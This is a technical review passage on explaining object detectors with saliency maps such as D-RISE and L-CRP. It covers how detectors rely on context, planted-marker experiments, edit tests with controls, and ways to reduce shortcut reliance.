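The average photograph shows what usually surrounds the object, and the average map shows which parts of that scene the detector uses. For "person", the map was strongest on the upper body. For "giraffe", the saliency spread over the whole animal, and the average shows the outlines of giraffes facing left and right. For "sink", the map showed high saliency above the box, which led Petsiuk and colleagues to notice that COCO's annotators had left the tap out of the box.

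These averages took a lot of computation. For YOLOv3, Petsiuk and colleagues used about 40,000 images and 5,000 masks on a 30 by 30 grid. At their reported 70 seconds per image, that is 32 days on one graphics card. For the slower Faster R-CNN, they used only 5,000 images and 2,000 masks, which is about four days at the same rate per mask. Studying a single class can take far less computation, because averaging a few hundred detections already removes much of the noise.

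Averaging the maps does not remove blur, because the blur surrounds the object in every map. Rescaling also enlarges the blur around small objects. On a 640-pixel image, a 30 by 30 grid can spread colour about 43 pixels, which is more than the width of a 30-pixel ball but only a seventh of the width of a 300-pixel bed. The class average for balls will therefore have a wide halo even if the detector never uses their surroundings.

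Averaging the maps separately for small, medium and large detections can help distinguish blur from context. Petsiuk and colleagues split snowboard detections this way. A halo that shrinks relative to the box as the objects get larger is probably blur, while a patch that stays in the same relative position, like the tap above a sink, is more likely to be context.

### What averages hide

An average saliency map can miss a cue that appears in few images or in varying places. If 2 percent of a class's photographs contain a watermark with a centred value of 0.5, the watermark contributes at most 0.01 to the average, and less if its position varies. If a detector uses the left side of some objects and the right side of others, the average map will make it seem to use both sides of each.

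Clustering groups similar maps before they are averaged. Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered maps from an image classifier in 2019, and one group showed that the classifier relied on a watermark in the PASCAL VOC photographs. Petsiuk and colleagues clustered their own COCO maps and found no such anomaly, but mirror-image maps ended up in separate groups, which suggests that the clustering picked up real differences in layout.

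Their result is mildly reassuring about COCO, but they could still have missed a rare shortcut. A cue in 1 percent of 500 maps affects only five, and clustering the maps into a handful of groups may well put those five in with the rest. A simpler method to use alongside clustering is to sort the maps by their highest centred value outside the larger box, then look through the top 20 photographs for anything they have in common.

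Averaging and clustering can't show how the detector treats images that are absent from the collection. The class averages include only objects that the detector found. If it finds cows on grass but misses them in barns, the average map for "cow" leaves out the cows in barns. Adding maps for the missed objects, with the human annotations as targets, would fill part of this gap. These maps are better averaged separately, because successful detections usually outnumber misses and would dominate a joint average.

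### When reliance on context is sound

The review *Context in object detection* (2025) notes that surroundings can help a detector identify an object that is partly hidden, or whose edges and corners are not enough by themselves. They also reduce the area it has to search. On this view, a detector that ignored the road when looking for a distant car would lose useful information, so colour outside the box is not in itself a problem.

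The opposing worry is that surroundings change more easily than objects do. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested five detectors on objects from COCO photographs placed against new natural backgrounds. Depending on the detector, missed objects rose by 90 to 227 percent and total detections fell by 31 to 44 percent. False detections also fell, and the detectors mostly missed objects rather than mislabeling them.

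Those increases are relative to the original number of misses, so if a detector normally misses 10 objects out of 100, a rise of 227 percent means about 33 misses. A cluttered new background can also make an object harder to pick out, whether or not the two normally go together. When Zlotnikov and colleagues used plain single-colour backgrounds, misses rose by only 13 percent on average. But those images could contain several objects, which still provided context for one another, so the two results are not directly comparable.

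They also scored each pairing of object and scene by how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict. The detectors did best at intermediate scores and worse at both extremes, which suggests that the most typical surroundings are not always best. Zlotnikov and colleagues report the same tendency in unaltered COCO photographs, so it is less likely that the editing alone caused it.

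How much a model can gain from context also depends on its training data. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) measures this for farm and plant images as the margin by which a classifier's accuracy on small patches exceeds chance. The margin was 7.8 percentage points on a sugarcane dataset, 6.2 on PlantVillage and only 0.03 on PlantDoc, while four other datasets had margins large enough to count as high bias. A large margin is a reason to look closely at a model's maps, but it doesn't prove that the model depends on those patches when the whole plant is visible.

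Both views can be right about the same detector. Suppose that using context lowers the miss rate from 10 to 6 percent in familiar scenes but raises it from 10 to 40 percent in unfamiliar ones. On a test set with 2 percent unfamiliar scenes, the detector misses 6.7 percent of objects with context and 10 percent without it. The advantage disappears once unfamiliar scenes make up about 12 percent of the set. A fixed camera above a harbour may never record that many unfamiliar scenes, but for a car even 2 percent may be too many if they include a pedestrian on a motorway.

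It may be possible to reduce the risk by making detectors less dependent on context, without losing accuracy in familiar scenes. Zlotnikov and colleagues trained detectors on images with altered contexts, and every version did better than an ordinarily trained detector on both the altered and the original test images. Some of the gain on the original images may come from more varied training data.

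## Confirming that a detector relies on a shortcut

If the map for a sink is bright over the tap, the detector probably uses the tap. To confirm this, one can remove the tap from the photographs and count how many sinks the detector still finds. Two groups of researchers planted a cue in the training images to test how well maps reveal it.

### Planted markers

Petsiuk and colleagues put a round marker at a top corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in COCO, then trained YOLOv3 on these images for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). On unmarked test images, mean average precision fell by 10.96 percent for hydrants and 12.69 percent for stop signs, but did not fall for the other classes. These are relative falls, so a precision of 0.60 would drop to about 0.53. The detector had learned to use the marker but could still detect hydrants and stop signs fairly well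 without it.

They then moved the marker around in test photographs of hydrants:

| Position of the marker | Effect | Cause given in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Well away from the hydrant | A false hydrant in the background | The marker |
| Well away from the hydrant | The label "bottle" on the real hydrant | Main text: the hydrant's top, which looks like a bottle top. Caption: the marker |
| Inside the hydrant's box | A narrower box than with the marker at the corner | The marker's new position |

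The map for the false hydrant correctly highlighted the marker. The class-average map also had a bright patch at the top left corner, which someone who knew nothing about the marker could have noticed. However, the paper presents individual examples and doesn't report how often the maps highlighted the marker.

Knowing that the marker was planted doesn't settle which of the two conflicting explanations of the "bottle" error is right. Erasing the marker from that photograph and running the detector again would help. If the label were still "bottle", the hydrant alone would be enough to cause the error.

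Yamauchi and colleagues planted a stronger shortcut by placing a square marker just outside the upper right corner of the bounding box in about 70 percent of their training images. The marker was the same for all seven classes, so the detector, DETR, still needed the object to choose a label. The other 30 percent showed objects of the same classes with no marker and no annotation, which taught DETR to treat unmarked objects as background. Its mean average precision was 83.41 percent on marked test images and 34.73 percent on unmarked ones. This relative fall of 58 percent is much larger than the one for hydrants, probably because the training penalised DETR for detecting unmarked objects, which the YOLOv3 training never did.

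D-RISE highlighted only the marker in the examples, whereas VX-CODE, which searches for patches that work together, highlighted both the marker and the object. The averages over the seven classes show the same difference:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 0.686 | 0.015 |
| VX-CODE | 0.867 | 0.036 |

Removing the marker is enough to end the detection, so a map that highlights only the marker scores very well on deletion. The same map scores badly on insertion because both the marker and the object are needed to restore the detection.

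A simple calculation suggests why the object was so faint. Suppose the marker fills one mask cell and the object fills nine, and the detector needs to see the marker and at least five of the object's cells. At a keep probability of 0.5, showing the marker raises the average score by 0.5. Showing one of the object's cells makes a difference only when the marker and exactly four of the other eight cells are visible, so it raises the average by 0.5 × 70/256, or 0.14. The marker is then almost four times as bright as any part of the object, even though the detector needs both. When one small cue is much brighter than the rest of a D-RISE map, the detector may still depend on the object. Hiding the object and leaving the cue visible is a quick way to check.

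Planted markers are easier to find than most real shortcuts because they are small, have sharp edges and always appear in the same place relative to the object, and because the researchers know what they are looking for. A real shortcut may be a kind of light, a camera angle or a field of grass that covers half the picture, and it may have no obvious name. If the detector needs some grass but no particular patch, each patch may look unimportant. A method that misses a planted marker is unlikely to find anything subtler, but finding the marker is only weak evidence that the method will find real shortcuts.

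### Removing the cue, with a control

Once a map has suggested a cue, an experiment on edited photographs can test it:

1. Write down the cue and the expected effect, such as "without the tap, the detector will miss more sinks".
2. Collect photographs that contain both the object and the cue. Use new photographs, not the ones that led to the suspicion, and include objects the detector misses.
3. Make two edited copies of each photograph. In one, remove the cue. In the other, the control, remove something else of equal area at a similar distance from the object, using the same editing method.
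4. Run the detector on the original and both copies at its usual confidence cutoff. Count an object as found if a box with the right label has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the annotated box.
5. Subtract the detection rate without the cue from the rate with the control edit.

Including missed objects matters because a test that uses only detected objects starts with a detection rate of 100 percent, which can only fall. Even a harmless edit that moved some detections above the cutoff and others below it would then seem harmful.

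Here is an invented example with 200 sinks:

| Version of the photograph | Sinks found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 184 | 92% |
| Tap removed | 142 | 71% |
| Control edit | 180 | 90% |

Removing the tap lowers the rate by 21 points. The control edit lowers it by 2 points, which estimates the damage from editing, so the remaining 19 points are due to the tap.

The uncertainty of this figure depends on how many sinks change from found to missed between the two edited copies. Let $b$ be the number found only with the control edit, $c$ the number found only with the tap removed, and $n$ the total. If $b$ is 42 and $c$ is 4, the standard error is

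$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{46 - 38^2/200}}{200} \approx 0.031$$

The 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 13 to 25 points. With only 20 sinks and the same proportions, the interval would be about three times as wide and would include zero.

The control should be about as hard to edit out as the cue. Removing a shiny tap may leave smears, while removing a patch of plain tiles hardly changes the picture. A soap bottle of similar size to the tap is a fairer control, but using it slightly changes what the test measures, which is now how much more the tap matters than another object near the sink.

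In this example the detector still finds 71 percent of the sinks without their taps, so the tap helps but is usually not essential. The tap is a sensible cue in ordinary kitchens, but less so for a detector that sorts second-hand sinks in a warehouse, where few will have taps. Photographs from the warehouse would be a useful second test because they need no editing, although those sinks will differ from kitchen sinks in other ways.

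Sometimes the map is bright over the tap, but removing the tap doesn't change the detector's output. The map may still be right, because D-RISE measures the tap's effect with about half of the rest of the image hidden. Removing the tap better shows how the detector treats photographs like these. Repeating the edit on a separate set of photographs of partly hidden sinks would show whether the tap matters when the basin is harder to see.

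### Adding the cue where there is no object

The reverse test adds the cue to photographs without the object and counts false detections. In another invented example, a detector reports a sink in 2 of 200 photographs of kitchen worktops without sinks. It reports a sink in 26 of the 200 when a tap is added to the wall, and in 4 when a kettle of the same size is added in the same place. With the kettle result as the baseline, the tap therefore causes false detections in about 11 percent of the photographs.

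Removing a cue and adding it can give opposite results. If either the tap or the basin is enough for a detection, removing the tap has no effect, but adding one can produce a false sink detection. If the detector needs both, removing the tap ends the detection, and adding one to a bare wall has no effect. The hydrant detector was closer to the first case, since it could detect hydrants without the marker but sometimes reported a hydrant where there was only a marker.

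The control object has to go in the same place as the cue, because position can strongly affect whether a detector finds an object. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) describes a test in which a generative model painted robots at random places on a road. Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for objects described in text, repeatedly missed the robots in certain parts of the picture, though it could easily find the same kind of object elsewhere.

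### Faults in the edited images

Generative models can spoil these tests. *Consistency Beyond Contrast* (2026) first used tools such as Glide and Inpaint Anything to replace backgrounds, and reports major faults with them. Among other problems, the border between object and background was often blurry, and the tools tended to add objects that seemed to go with the one in the foreground. In the sink experiment, a tool might paint a new tap where the old one had been. Someone should therefore check the edited images before running the detector and discard the failures, along with the other copies of the same photograph.

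Blank backgrounds avoid extra objects, but they are still backgrounds and can affect the features a network computes inside the object. Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, found this effect in image retrieval, where a network turns an object into a list of numbers and a search finds the objects with the most similar numbers. They replaced everything around the object with grey and averaged the network's features only over the object's own pixels. The ten networks they tested kept between 28 and 67 percent of their accuracy on full images. When a search failed, the object's numbers had become more similar to those of objects on plain backgrounds than to those of its own category.

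The loss was greatest for small objects. On average, the ten networks kept 20 percent of their accuracy on the smallest third of objects and 80 percent on the largest third. Meivar and Avidan did not test detectors, but the networks inside detectors combine information over large areas in the same way. An average over all objects could hide a strong effect on the small ones, so it helps to report the results of an edit test separately for small and large objects.

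*Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (Yang, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) provides ready-made images for some of these tests. They replaced objects in COCO photographs with generated ones, producing 97,722 images, and used large vision-language models to label whether each new object fits its scene. Because the replaced objects belong to COCO's classes, the collection is better suited to testing a cue such as a dog beside a frisbee than one such as a tap, which COCO does not annotate.

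### Moved objects and new backgrounds

Researchers were already editing images to study context before D-RISE. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one COCO photograph, pasted it into a picture of a living room and moved it step by step across the scene. At some positions the detector missed the elephant or called it a chair. It also stopped detecting or relabeled other objects, including some that the elephant did not touch.

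To measure how often a pasted object disturbs the detection of other objects, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved pasted objects across 29 images and compared the detections of the original objects before and after. They counted a position as affected if the average overlap between matching boxes fell below 0.5, with a missing box counting as zero. This happened at 20.6 percent of positions, but at only 4.5 percent when the pasted object did not overlap any original detection. Most of the disturbance therefore came from covering the original objects. The remaining effect may not be due to context either, because, as they point out, pasted objects have unnaturally sharp edges and non-maximum suppression can pass a change from one box to the next.

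In another experiment, they looked at a partly visible cat that YOLOv3 had labelled "zebra":

| Pixels changed | Label |
|---|---|
| None | zebra |
| Everything outside the box set to black | zebra |
| Everything except the cat set to black | cat |
| As above, with random noise outside the box | dog |

The background inside the box was enough to keep the wrong label, even with everything outside the box hidden. Someone who checked the saliency map only for colour outside the box could have missed this. In the last row, filling the area outside the box with noise produced a new error, so the choice of fill can itself cause errors.

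More recent work edits images more carefully. Zlotnikov and colleagues, whose benchmark also replaces whole backgrounds, moved single objects within their own photographs and filled the gaps with an inpainting model. The five detectors kept an average of 94 percent of their accuracy across several distances. Rotating an object in place left 57 percent, and shrinking it left 81 percent. They count all these edits as changes to the object's relation to its context. But rotating and shrinking an object also change how it looks, so moving it is the cleanest of the three tests of reliance on context, and its effect was mild.

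The choice of replacement background affects how many objects the detector misses. In the tests with plain backgrounds, missed objects rose by 13 percent on a single colour, 20 percent on a smooth gradient and 32 percent on blurry noise. All three remove the original scene completely, so the differences must come from the replacements. An experiment with only one replacement background can't separate the effect of losing the old context from the effect of adding the new one.

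Zlotnikov and colleagues also report that most of the missed objects did not have detections just below the confidence cutoff. The detectors seemed to form fewer usable candidates. If so, lowering the cutoff will not recover many of the objects that a detector misses in unfamiliar surroundings.

### Seals on ice

Two related studies of seals show how easily a test of the object can be mistaken for a test of context. In *On Thin Ice*, Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025) trained Faster R-CNN to find harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay. They kept only photographs with at least one seal on floating ice, so the detector could plausibly have learned to use the ice as a shortcut.

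They first made maps with LIME and two white-box methods related to Grad-CAM. The map's highest point was inside the seal's box in 92 percent of cases for LIME, and in 95 and 70 percent for the other two. Then they edited the seals in 76 test images. Covering parts of a seal with a plain fill ended the detection in 97 percent of cases, compared with 80 percent for noise and 21 percent for blur. They conclude that the detector relies on the seal's body rather than on contextual shortcuts.

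The edits support only the first half of that conclusion. All of them were on the seal or right beside it, so a detector that needed both a seal and ice would have failed just as often. Zhou and colleagues made no control edits elsewhere in the image, and they used a search to find the patches that lowered the confidence most, which makes a high success rate less surprising. The LIME maps are also weak evidence, because they modified LIME to suppress regions far from any detection. They acknowledge that their edits may not separate the effect of removing evidence from the effect of damaging the image.

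The maps were more useful for explaining false detections. In one photograph the detector reported a seal, with a confidence of 0.58, on a patch of black ice, and all three maps highlighted the ice. The ice is a plausible explanation for the error, and an obvious remedy is to train on more photographs of black ice without seals.

The companion study, *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), tests context directly, though with a different detector, YOLOv9. It placed seals cut out of 44 photographs into 15 generated scenes, including deserts, offices and cities. The detector lost the seals in only 42 of the 660 new images, or 6.4 percent. A third of these losses were on beaches, where the rate was 32 percent. The detector also detected seals where there were none in some of the new scenes, such as those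 with clouds.

This is good evidence that YOLOv9 does not need ice to recognise a seal that is easy to see. It is weaker evidence about difficult seals, because the experiment used only the 44 test photographs in which the detector had already found a seal with a confidence of at least 0.40. It left out the other 32, where context may matter most.

Aghakishiyeva and colleagues also tried to replace the seals with boats. Only 20 of the 44 attempts produced a convincing boat, and the detector still labelled half of those boats as seals. The team suggests that the detector confuses the textures and outlines of boats with those of seals. But the inpainting model generated each boat inside a seal-shaped hole, so part of the seal's outline may have survived. *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis* (2026) uses the same seal case to argue for inpainting over blur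 or black patches, because inpainting gives both the detector and the expert a plausible scene. That scene can still contain traces of the original object, as the boat images may have.

### Naming the cue with L-CRP

In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) object that input-pixel maps often resemble the predicted box or outline and so add little to it. They also point out that these maps show where the evidence is but not what the detector recognised there. A bright patch over a tap could mean the detector responds to the tap's shape, to shiny metal or to the edge where the wall meets the worktop.

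The first complaint is less convincing for maps that highlight a tap above the box or a marker beside it. The second applies to every D-RISE map. Editing the image can partly address it, for example by repainting the tap matt black while keeping its shape, but someone has to think of each possibility before testing it.

Their own method, L-CRP, looks for the answer inside the network. It treats each channel of a layer (a set of units that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image) as one concept. It works in four steps:

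1. Start from the class score of one detection and work backwards through the layers, dividing each unit's share of the score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a share of 0.6 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 0.45 and 0.15.
2. At a chosen layer, keep the share of one channel, discard the others and continue back to the pixels. The result is a map for that channel alone.
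3. Collect the images in which the channel contributed most, so that a person can name the pattern, such as "dog" or "waves".
4. Calculate the fraction of the channel's positive contribution that lies outside the object's box, averaged over many detections. This is its context score.

Dreyer and colleagues checked the context scores by changing the backgrounds of objects with noise and plain colours and measuring how much each channel's contribution changed. The correlation between the scores and the measured changes was 0.80 for YOLOv5 and 0.71 for YOLOv6. The scores are therefore a reasonable guide to which channels depend on the background, at least when the background changes in these artificial ways.

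In YOLOv6, channels that respond to dogs contributed to detections of frisbees. When the researchers painted a dog out of one photograph, the detector missed the frisbee. Switching off the dog channels lowered the frisbee's logit, the score before its conversion to a probability, by about 6 percent in photographs with both a dog and a frisbee, but made no significant difference in photographs without a dog. A 6 percent drop is small, and would take a logit of 2 to 1.88 and the probability from 0.88 to 0.87. The missed frisbee is a larger effect, but it comes from one photograph with no control edit, so it doesn't show how often a missing dog makes the detector fail.

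The pattern was stronger for surfboards. Switching off channels for people affected surfboard detection more than switching off channels for surfboards affected person detection. In the training data, 97 percent of surfboards appear with a person but only 5 percent of people appear with a surfboard, so a person is a far more dependable cue for a surfboard than a surfboard is for a person. Counting how often objects appear together takes very little effort and can help identify cues to test before making any saliency maps.

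L-CRP takes seconds per image where D-RISE takes minutes, but it needs full access to the network. It explains the class score but not the position of the box. The names of the channels also depend on human judgement, and the same channel may respond to context for one class and to the object itself for another. In YOLOv6, for example, a texture that appeared in the water around boats also appeared in blankets on beds and in the feathers of birds.

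### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to train the detector on more objects without the cue. Zlotnikov and colleagues' gains from altered training images are the best evidence here that this can work for detectors. *A Simple Background Augmentation Method for Object Detection with Diffusion Model* (2024) describes how to produce such images from COCO. A generative model changes the background but not the annotated objects, so the original boxes can be reused. In one example, the model puts a purple sky behind a stop sign.

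Another approach is to train the model to respond the same way to an object when its background changes. *Consistency Beyond Contrast* adds a term to the training loss to do this and reports that it made detectors more robust in all the settings tested. For retrieval, Meivar and Avidan trained a small additional network to keep the numbers representing an object stable as its surroundings disappeared. On full images from a standard benchmark, this raised mean average precision by 3.6 to 11.9 points. A more ordinary kind of fine-tuning did not produce the same gains, which makes it more likely that the reduced dependence on context caused the improvement, although the result may not carry over to detectors.

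*Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) summarises methods that evaluate a model by its performance on its worst group, the one where cue and label disagree. They improve that performance by giving the group more weight in training or by retraining only the last layer. Suppose a detector finds 95 percent of 900 cows on grass but 40 percent of 100 cows elsewhere. Its overall rate is 89.5 percent, so the problem is visible only when the second group is scored separately. Someone has to identify the groups before using these methods, and a saliency map and an edit test can help with that.

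For the seals, both studies recommend adding the confusing cases, such as black ice and boats, to the training data. Neither reports retraining a detector to see whether this works.

Edited training images can also create a new shortcut. If every pasted object has a slightly blurry border, the detector may learn to rely on the border, much as YOLOv3 learned to rely on the marker on hydrants. Pasting some objects back into their own backgrounds won't prevent this, because those objects have the border too. Pasting in unlabelled things as well works better, because a border then doesn't always indicate an annotated object. After retraining, the removal and reverse tests should use a different editing tool from the one that made the training images. Otherwise, a better result may only mean that the detector has adapted to the original tool's edits.
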